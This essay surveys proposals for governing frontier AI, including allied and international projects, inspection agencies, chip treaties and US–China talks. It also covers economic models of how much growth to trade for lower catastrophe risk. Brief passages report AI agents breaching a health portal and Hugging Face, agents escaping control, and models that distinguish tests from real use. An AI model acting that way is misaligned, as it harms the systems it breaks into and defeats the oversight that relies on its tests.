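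In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions two kinds of shares that would separate profit from control. Non-voting shares would give citizens part of the profits, while a "golden share" would let the government veto decisions that threatened public safety. A golden share suits the safety aim better, because its holder can stop a model without a stake in the company's share price.

### An allied public-private partnership

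Belfield proposes an international inspection agency, a treaty on chips, and a joint project in which the United States would build frontier AI with its allies and leading Western companies. The project's members could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which an American company leads, firms in allied countries do part of the work, and each ally's contribution affects its access.

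The partners would first commit to buying the next generation of AI chips. They would use the chips to build a large computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train one frontier model, with tests before, during and after training. If this pilot worked, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips only to the partnership, at least for a time. Private developers would then have to join the partnership, train smaller models or build on its models. Companies could still profit, and licensed firms in each country could adapt the models and sell access to them.

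Belfield ranks this project against the alternatives on seven properties, where 1 is best and 3 is worst.

| Property | Companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

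A national project ranks first on security because a government can impose strict vetting and has no foreign partners to monitor. As an example of the risk from partners, Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who spied for the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project. In an allied project, American security services would guard the clusters to limit that risk.

The national project ranks last on misuse because a government could turn it against democracy at home. Such a project could be kept secret, as the Manhattan Project's funding was, even from the vice president and Congress. Allies and companies that were paying for a project would demand information about it, which would make a secret plan harder to carry out. For the same reason, Belfield expects rivals to find an allied project less provocative. China would have less cause to fear a surprise attack if Washington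 first had to persuade several other governments, and the partnership could reassure China by showing it edited test results.

The rankings are based on judgement, and the worst ranking matters most because a project that never starts provides none of the other benefits. Belfield also concedes that the partnership would be more bureaucratic than private development, might stifle different approaches and could reduce about four frontier projects to one. Secrecy could feed the kind of panic that drove Cold War arms races. China would still be shut out of the best chips and might feel threatened. The F-35, which Belfield uses as his model, is notorious for delays and overspending.

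His answer to gridlock is that Washington would make the decisions, while allies could object or leave but not vote. This creates another weakness, because the claims about misuse and peace depend on allies being able to restrain Washington. Their best way to do that is to withhold money or equipment, such as Dutch chipmaking machines or Taiwanese chips, but this would be much less effective once the cluster is built.

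Belfield also argues that costs will outgrow private budgets. He estimated that a frontier training run around 2030 would require hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI raised $122 billion, a substantial part of such a sum, from private investors in March 2026, according to Nairametrics. But the company later cut the target for its next round from at least $30 billion to $15–20 billion amid doubts about AI spending.

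### Laboratories shared between countries

Many people call a joint project of this kind a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) credits the proposal to the scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted a laboratory that shared its results with the world. Sharing results so openly is hard when the models are dangerous. Belfield adds that CERN can include rival states because particle physics has few military uses, and he rejects a joint US–Chinese frontier project as neither feasible nor desirable.

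A shared laboratory could focus on work other than building frontier models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes three kinds of laboratory: one for frontier AI, one for public goods such as clean energy, and one for safety research. The safety project in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) would have its own computing power and study models under agreements with the companies that develop them. It would be much easier to set up than a frontier laboratory, but the companies would still own the models and decide how fast to develop them.

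*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a multinational laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would require cloud providers to block any outside training run above a set size, and the paper suggests 10^24 computing operations. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's for frontier models, so the ban would cover many models besides the largest.

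MAGIC would first try to build systems that it could prove safe and that matched existing models. It would then expand their abilities slowly, stopping if it could no longer prove them safe. Its early products would be narrow scientific tools, perhaps for medicine, and all members would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues put safety ahead of economic growth and national advantage. They accept that safer designs may be less capable, that a single laboratory might innovate less than many, and that wide membership makes secrets harder to keep. They do not try to show that states would agree to the ban.

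Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a monopoly designed to be acceptable to Washington. It would be modelled on Intelsat, through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The project would own the models but hire companies to develop them. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other founding members 15 per cent between them. Ten per cent would be shared among all countries that followed the rules, and other states and companies could buy the rest. Shareholders would receive profits in proportion to their equity, but companies would have no vote.

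Washington could win ordinary votes alone, but releasing a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founding members. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. These measures would give allies a stronger check than Belfield's right to object, although the note expresses doubt that Washington would accept the switches.

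### Crash programmes and nationalization

A national crash programme puts speed first. In 2024, a US congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse, who quotes this call, takes no position on whether the government should centralise development, but asks what would make such a programme less dangerous. In her proposal, Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or refuse new training runs. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and before each new stage the project would have to make a positive case that it was safe to continue.

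She would also have the programme keep the option of abandoning the race if it could not control what it was building. This is the hardest feature to preserve, because a government that had justified the programme by the need to beat China would have to explain why it was stopping. A board with legal authority could resist pressure to continue better than an advisory one, but Congress could still replace or overrule it.

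The government could run such a programme without taking over any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president require firms to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of scarce materials. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government might use the act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though she notes that lawyers dispute this reading. Belfield sees the act mainly as a way to give government orders priority.

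Nationalization would transfer AI companies to the state. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, October 2026) called AI a weapon of mass destruction that "can't be left in the hands of oligarchs". A government that took this view could put safety first, but ownership would not oblige it or its successors to do so. Buying OpenAI and Anthropic at their November 2026 values would cost about $2.5 trillion, before any payment for the AI divisions of Google and Meta. Belfield expects seizure without payment to meet fierce legal and political opposition. Staff receive much of their pay in shares, so a low price could also drive away the people the government most needed.

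### Objections and replies

The most serious objection to combining AI development into a single project is that it would concentrate power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that without competitors, fewer outsiders would have the skill and motive to expose abuses, including AI systems secretly loyal to one person. Supporters reply that a few companies already hold this power, and that courts, Congress and allied governments could oversee a public project. But those companies can at least check one another, and a project with much better AI than anyone else might ignore its overseers. Forethought concludes, with much uncertainty, that centralising would probably do more harm than good.

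Centralising AI development could also alarm China into speeding up its own work, stealing models or even blockading Taiwan. Supporters usually reply that pooling computing power would give the West a longer lead, and so more time to pause near the most dangerous stage. The West would gain that time only if China's response did not use it up. Including allies in the project might soften China's response, but only if China believed they could restrain Washington.

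A monopoly would also have less reason than competing companies to sell its best AI cheaply and widely, though licensing many firms to adapt its models would restore some competition. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country's advantage depends on the benefits it accumulates over years, minus the losses from accidents, which is another reason not to sacrifice wide use for speed. A country that reached advanced AI second could overtake the first if it handled accidents better.

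Belfield observes that the US government has had little interest or experience in large state-run projects for decades. For this reason, both his proposed partnership and the Intelsat proposal would rely on private developers. But officials would then depend on contractors for technical advice, much as regulators now depend on the companies they regulate.

### What governments had built by late 2026

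The main American project is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. It is closer to public purchasing than to the Manhattan Project, with which it was compared at launch. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and industry another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, research teams usually keep their inventions and the government gets the right to use them.

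Genesis therefore puts economic benefit and national interest first, and gives the government no new power to halt a company's frontier model. Its director, Darío Gil, wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade. FedScoop reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, less than half a per cent of what OpenAI raised in March. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that Gil also had to deny diverting other research money to the mission.

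Gulf investors have bought stakes directly in American developers. Nairametrics reports that the Saudi company Humain put $3 billion into xAI in February 2026, and that a group from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's funding round in November. These minority stakes give investors a share of any profits, but do not by themselves let them stop a model's development or release.

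## Agreements and institutions between states

A government that owned every AI laboratory in its country could halt them all, but it would need an agreement with other states to halt any abroad. Several writers have designed institutions that would hold rivals to the same limits, mostly by adapting those that govern nuclear technology. Diplomacy so far has been much more modest: a series of summits, a shared scientific report and, since September 2026, a dialogue between the United States and China.

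### The case for joint limits

AI accidents and attacks easily cross borders, and a catastrophe could too. Australia announced in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A state that speeds up its AI development keeps most of the advantage, while other states bear part of the added danger. If every state speeds up for this reason, all of them may face more risk than any would choose if it could bind the others.

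A joint limit also puts each state at less of a disadvantage than delaying alone. In the earlier hypothetical example, a delay that raised the rival's chance of taking the lead by five percentage points had to cut the probability of catastrophe by 5.1 points to be worthwhile. If the rival delays for just as long, neither side gains an advantage, and a cut of 0.1 points is enough. A joint delay should also reduce the probability of catastrophe more, because both projects slow down instead of one. So a government that badly wants to win can still prefer a joint limit to a race, provided it can tell whether its rival is keeping to the limit.

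*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on whether slowing AI development would make states safer. Miles Brundage argues that rivalry already leads companies to cut corners on safety, and that the consequences grow as AI becomes more capable. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states cannot tell how close their rivals are to a breakthrough, so a faster and more open race might be more stable. But inspections would also reduce that uncertainty, so her argument is a stronger objection to a secretive slowdown than to a monitored one.

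James Fearon argues in his chapter that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block every missile. If he is right, a nuclear power can come second in AI without becoming defenceless, so it has less reason to race and can risk accepting limits. Karl Mueller cautions that leaders may still race, or even attack, because they wrongly believe AI can give a decisive advantage.

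### An inspection agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sets standards for nuclear safeguards, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Belfield, who also designed the allied partnership described earlier, proposes an International AI Agency that would do the same three jobs for frontier AI. The agency would allow large training runs but require those above a threshold, currently about 10^26 computing operations, to meet common standards for risk assessment, testing and protection against theft.

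Belfield proposes building the agency in stages. National testing institutes would first evaluate new models and compare testing methods, and governments would turn the best methods into common standards. The agency would then check whether companies had published what they promised and followed it. Later it would monitor computing remotely, and eventually its inspectors would visit the largest data centres. This could take a long time, since the IAEA did not adopt its own model inspection agreement until the early 1970s.

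Members would gain some assurance that others were not undercutting them, and companies could take one set of tests instead of several. The agency would also help poorer members acquire skills and computing power, and support AI projects for the public good. This support would give states without frontier developers a reason to join.

An international AI agency would have little power of its own over a state that broke its rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. If an AI agency also relied on the Security Council, each of these states, the two that matter most in frontier AI, could block any punishment of itself.

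Belfield compares his agency with an International AI Organisation that Robert Trager and others proposed in 2023. That organisation would certify countries rather than inspect companies and data centres, much as the UN's aviation body checks countries' oversight of flying. This would expose fewer secrets, but it depends on each country having a competent regulator, and the United States still has no federal law on frontier safety.

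China also seems unlikely to join an inspection agency. Belfield sees the advantage of including every country that develops frontier AI, but thinks general hostility, Chinese anger over chip controls and Western fears of espionage make an agency of American allies more likely. Chatham House judges that Beijing cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. An agency without China could improve its members' tests, but the United States would still have its main reason to hurry, which is competition with China.

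### A treaty on chips

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons for now but promise to pursue disarmament. Under Belfield's version, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would promise not to export large numbers of advanced AI chips to any state that the inspection agency had not found compliant.

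Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would first report transfers of these chips to a shared registry. Random audits would follow, and if a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Manufacturers would add security features to the hardware. Members would make sales depend on compliance with the agency's standards only after these steps. Most electronics trade would continue as before, because these chips make up less than 1 per cent of even high-end chips.

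A state that broke the rules would lose access to new chips until it complied again. This could hurt even a state with a stockpile, because chips go out of date within a few years. Mueller observes that rewards between rivals work best when they continue only as long as the good behaviour does, and a supply of chips fits this description. The nuclear treaty has no equivalent for a state that already has what it needs. North Korea, for example, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, with plutonium from its own reactor.

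Offering advanced chips in exchange for safety commitments is least attractive to China, the country that most needs persuading. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's comment that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s while China built up its own chip industry. Bessent thinks that industry is "probably many years behind", so Nvidia's best chips might still tempt Beijing. But if Washington relaxes its export controls for money or goodwill, it will have less to trade for safety commitments.

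Critics of the nuclear treaty object that it divides the world into states that may have a dangerous technology and states that may not. Belfield expects similar complaints from large chip buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He replies that export controls already restrict these states, and that his agreement would at least give them and China a way to have the restrictions lifted. Enforcement would still be unequal, because the United States could readily cut off Saudi Arabia, but only close US allies, such as Taiwan or the Netherlands, could withhold anything important from the United States.

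### A cartel for military AI

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, doubt that states can control AI itself. They place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly identical and it is widespread in both sectors. A state could easily pass off a military project as a civilian one. Inspectors could detect this only by looking so closely that they would expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses.

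An alternative proposal is to make military AI recognisable. The leading states and companies would form a cartel and set common standards for putting AI into weapons, such as distinct hardware, verifiable watermarks or special safety protocols. A rival could then tell a military system from a civilian one without examining every data centre. The cartel would restrict how military AI can be disguised, not how capable it can be, and its members would enforce the standards themselves without waiting for a universal treaty.

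States would gain a clearer view of each other's forces, which would make later limits on weapons easier to negotiate. Companies would have commercial reasons to take part, because governments might pay more for approved systems, close their markets to outsiders and help with the cost of compliance. A company that cheated could lose those markets. Exclusion would have less effect on a great power with a large market of its own, and its rivals might respond by disguising their systems too.

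The cartel could work for drones, because military and farm drones can have visibly different hardware. It would work badly for hacking, because a model that finds software flaws for a bank to repair can find the same flaws for an attacker. It also wouldn't address accidents with civilian AI. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were not weapons, so a rule about marking weapons would not have applied to them.

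### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Belfield defends the comparison by arguing that training, like uranium enrichment, depends on equipment that governments can find and control. In 2024 he expected that a frontier training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Many steps in making those chips depend on one to three companies, while each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between six and 59 manufacturers.

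Inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing it, but a thief who copies a finished AI model leaves the original in place. Physics also determines how much uranium a bomb needs, while the computing power needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve. A fixed computing threshold would therefore miss a growing number of dangerous models each year. Belfield concedes that much better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would weaken his proposals.

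Nuclear weapons and frontier AI also differ in where the danger comes from. The nuclear treaty mainly stops weapons from spreading to new states, and deterrence discourages the states that already have them from using them. With frontier AI, the first catastrophe could come from a leading developer's own laboratory, without anyone deciding to attack. Neither deterrence nor a ban on spreading the technology would prevent that, so a useful AI treaty would have to restrict the leading developers more than the nuclear treaty restricts the nuclear powers.

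Governments also knew what nuclear weapons could do when they founded the IAEA, but they have no such evidence about loss of control over AI. Belfield hopes that tests will provide that evidence before a disaster does. Chatham House is less optimistic and expects lasting international rules to emerge only from a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating.

### From safety to impact

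Belfield expected the international AI summits to do much of the agency's early work. The first, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit, and its declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At Seoul in May 2024, governments said they would identify which levels of risk would be severe without safeguards, and aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

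Many of the companies did so, but the governments did not agree on thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. France had renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit, and its programme covered jobs, culture, public-interest AI and global governance as well as trust and safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. A year later, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi and emphasised development and wider access to AI.

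The summits' change of purpose gave more countries a reason to attend, because a government without frontier developers may want computing power for its universities more than it wants thresholds for models built in other countries. But the change left little time to negotiate limits, and the summits never got the permanent secretariat that Belfield thought could check whether companies had kept their promises.

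The summits' most durable product is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless rules, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed. It recommends no particular policy, leaving governments to weigh the risks against the benefits. It also warns that some models can distinguish tests from real use, which would make an inspection agency's results less reliable. China was among the report's backers, but the United States did not support it.

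On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on AI. They told the Council that AI could be a risk to all, according to the Associated Press. The Council can adopt measures that bind every UN member, but only if none of its five permanent members vetoes them. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI. President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

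### The US–China dialogue

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. The two countries had held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China objected there to American restrictions on its AI industry, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, their governments announced a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

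Neither leader presented the dialogue as a step towards slowing AI development. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as saying before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent suggested that the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both governments have reason to fear these dangers, whichever country leads in AI.

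InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House had not specified when the announced incident channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then need technical staff to run the system and a threshold for notifying the other side. The channel may therefore depend on a U.S. reporting law that Congress has not passed, and the administration has resisted rules of that kind.

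Shortly before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting on 19 November, Xi again urged cooperation against AI's safety risks. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials held the separate dialogue session due that month.

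Bessent did announce one substantive agreement the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI must not launch major military action on its own. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA reports that the new agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Bessent's summary also does not define a major action or explain how much a human must do, which matters because an officer who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may contribute very little.

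Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. An incident channel could still stop one side from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not give either side a reason to build such agents more slowly.

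### States that do not lead

Australia is not part of the US–China channel, even though an American company's agent reportedly breached Australia's health portal. Countries in this position bear part of the risk from frontier AI without much say in its development, yet many have priorities other than joint limits. Chatham House finds that middle powers are reluctant to support strict rules because they fear losing access to the best models. Many developing countries put computing power and infrastructure before regulation of their own.

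The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) argues that talk of an AI arms race harms countries by making them think they must choose between Washington and Beijing. It treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, whose benefits depend on how well a country uses it. It therefore recommends that governments find out where they depend on foreign suppliers, buy from domestic companies where that builds useful skills, and enforce competition law. Vietnam combines a national technology company and research on local-language models with foreign partnerships.

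China and the United States both offer other countries access to AI in ways that can make those countries dependent on them. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, in July 2026, according to Asia Times. The American chip rule of November requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Brazilian company may therefore find it easier to rent computing power from an American firm than to build its own data centre.

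A country's wish for independence can conflict with safety. The Bennett School essay recommends support for open-source models, which a country can run without a foreign company's permission. An inspection agency would want to test the most capable of these before their release, and might sometimes have to oppose it. If it did, a government that had built its public services on such models would want something in return, such as guaranteed access to a safer model.

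Some middle powers would have more bargaining power than others. Belfield's chip agreement would need Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as well as the United States, so these countries could demand a say in the tests and a share of the benefits before they agreed to withhold anything. Indonesia and Brazil have no comparable control over the chip supply. They could refuse to join, but under the agreement they would then lose access.

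## How much growth to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe

A six-week training delay, a licensing law and an inspection treaty all trade some growth for a lower chance of catastrophe. Under the earlier rule, the trade is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe (Δp) times the loss it would cause (L) is greater than the cost of the policy (C). Using an invented $10 trillion for L avoided the hardest step, putting a dollar value on people's deaths. Economists have a standard way of doing this, and a few have applied it to AI.

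### The price of a risk of death

The method starts from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, so it isn't the amount a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

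In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) converts the value of a life into a value per year. He calculates that a 40-year-old American with 40 years left and a life worth $10 million values each year at $250,000. That is about six times average consumption, which is around $40,000 a year. Jones uses this ratio, v, to compare growth with survival. If v is 6, a 1 per cent risk of extinction is as bad as a 6 per cent cut in everyone's consumption.

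### When to switch the AI off

Jones imagines an AI that raises consumption at a rate g for each year it runs and has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity's chance of having survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies the problem by assuming that all the growth and risk arrive at once, and that the survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

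One more year of use gains g and costs δ × v. Society should therefore keep the AI running while δ × v is less than g, and stop when

v = g/δ.

There is a stopping point because v rises as people grow richer. An extra dollar matters less to them, and they have a better life to lose.

If g is 10 per cent, about five times the usual American growth rate, and δ is 1 per cent, society should stop when v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how fast the benefit of extra consumption fades, which economists measure with a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the economists' measure of well-being, and v rises with the logarithm of consumption. For v to rise by 4, consumption has to grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The cumulative risk of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4),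 or 33 per cent.

When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Consumption has to rise by only 57 per cent, to c = 11/7, for v to reach 10.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Cumulative risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The answers differ so much because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, utility equals 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Unlimited wealth would therefore raise utility by only a sixth, while extinction would reduce it to zero. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so if AI made consumption infinite, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to trust the more cautious rows of the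 table.

Whether society should start using the AI at all doesn't depend on γ, the measure of risk aversion. If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption (v = 6), starting is worthwhile only if δ, the annual risk of extinction, is below one-sixth of the growth rate. That limit is 1.67 per cent a year when growth is 10 per cent, and would be 0.17 per cent if AI added just one percentage point to growth. Jones uses risks of 1 and 2 per cent, which he calls "completely made up". With 10 per cent growth, they fall on either side of the limit, so society should start at 1 per cent but never at 2 per cent.

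The result can also change with the value of a life-year relative to consumption. In a later paper, Jones puts American consumption at $56,000 a person, which lowers v to about 4.5 if a life-year is still worth $250,000. At a δ of 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is now higher than v, so a planner with logarithmic utility would run the AI for about five years instead of not at all.

Jones also assumes that growth stops when society stops using AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, assumes instead that the economy still grows by 2 per cent a year without AI. With nearly logarithmic utility, this shortens the optimal period of AI use from 37 years to 15, because society gives up less growth by stopping.

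Houlden then tests a six-month pause that permanently lowers the AI's annual risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, with AI growth at 30 per cent. The pause helps only when γ is low and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the pause achieves the larger reduction. A planner with a higher γ is more cautious and would run the AI for less time, so there are fewer years in which to benefit from the lower risk. Under Jones's rule, a planner with a γ of 2 would run this AI for only about five years, at a total risk of about 5 per cent. Cutting the annual risk by a tenth would lower that total by half a percentage point, too little to justify the delay. Houlden later corrected an error in a separate calculation of the best length of pause, and pausing now comes out better in some cases where it previously did not.

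### If AI also lengthens lives

AI that could raise growth to 10 per cent might also cure diseases. Jones includes this possibility in a second model, in which society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. He supposes that AI might cut the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the largest one-time risk worth taking.

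| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a cautious planner, longer life is worth far more than infinite wealth. The ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of extra years, because they are the same kind of thing that extinction would take away. Jones's planner discounts the future by 1 per cent a year for time and another 1 per cent for the chance of dying. If the chance of dying falls to 0.5 per cent, the total discount falls from 2 to 1.5 per cent, and the expected value of the future rises by a third even if nobody gets richer. The planner would then break even at a 25 per cent risk of extinction, because four-thirds times a 75 per cent chance of survival is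 1.

The strongest economic case for accepting a large risk from AI therefore rests on its medical benefits. That case holds only if the dangerous system is the only way to get the cures. If ordinary research or narrow scientific AI could deliver most of them, as planned for the proposed MAGIC laboratory, only the additional health benefits from the dangerous system count, and the acceptable risk falls back towards the figures for growth alone.

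### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes the arrival of AI as given and asks what a country should pay to make it safer. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual GDP per head (about $85,000). That would justify spending roughly 5 per cent of income a year for two decades, if the money could remove the whole risk.

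Since it probably can't, Jones multiplies three quantities to find the ratio of safety spending to consumption:

- the percentage by which extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, which he puts at 0.01 or more
- the risk itself, 1 per cent
- the value of a remaining life in years of consumption, about 180

The product is 0.018, so a cautious estimate is about 1.8 per cent of GDP. The full model gives a much higher figure. Its main case assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Even so, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent.

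Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. In 65 per cent of the runs it was worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, and in 33 per cent it was best to spend nothing. Those percentages depend on the ranges he chose, such as an extinction risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent, so they are not the odds that the spending is justified. Spending nothing was best when the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. For example, no spending is justified in the main case at a risk of 0.1 per cent.

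One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion, nearly 90 times what the federal government spent on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. Safety researchers probably could not use that much money well at short notice, and their ability to do so is the quantity Jones has the least evidence about. But a society can also give up some growth for safety by delaying AI development. At $10 million each, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3.4 quadrillion. A delay that cost $10 billion would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing them all by at least 1 in 340,000 and no rival gained from it.

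Jones uses Covid-19 to show that such sums are not absurd. The disease had a death rate of around 0.3 per cent, and Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in 2020, largely by avoiding activities that could infect them. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large as that death rate. An earlier estimate by Jones and two colleagues, which assumed a death rate of 0.44 per cent, found that Americans should have been willing to pay 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

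The comparison shows that people will accept large economic losses to reduce a risk of this size when they believe the risk is real. It doesn't show how much they should give up, and Jones concedes that few people think 4 per cent was optimal. The pandemic's losses were also brief, while the AI spending he considers would continue for a decade. Most importantly, people could see Covid patients dying and could protect themselves by staying at home, whereas nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe and staying at home would not prevent one.

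### Adopting AI slowly

The disaster in Jones's model is extinction, so his planner never learns anything from it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, studies a disaster that society survives but cannot fully undo. It describes an economy of many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. If the new technology turns out to be harmful, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back.

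Each year without a disaster is evidence that the technology is safe. Suppose people initially see a 50 per cent chance that the technology will cause a disaster, and think that if it will, the disaster arrives at a rate of 10 per cent a year. After ten years without one, they should lower that 50 per cent to 27 per cent, and after twenty years to 12 per cent. A sector should adopt the technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to abandon it. Sectors where the technology could do the least harm therefore adopt it first, and adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up only when a disaster has become unlikely.

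Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. A disaster caused by misuse would do more damage as the technology's abilities grow, and when most of the benefits lie in a much richer future, a short delay loses little of the total. This result holds only if a disaster would do great damage, and it may not hold at the very beginning. Still, it counters the common argument that a more powerful technology is always a reason to hurry.

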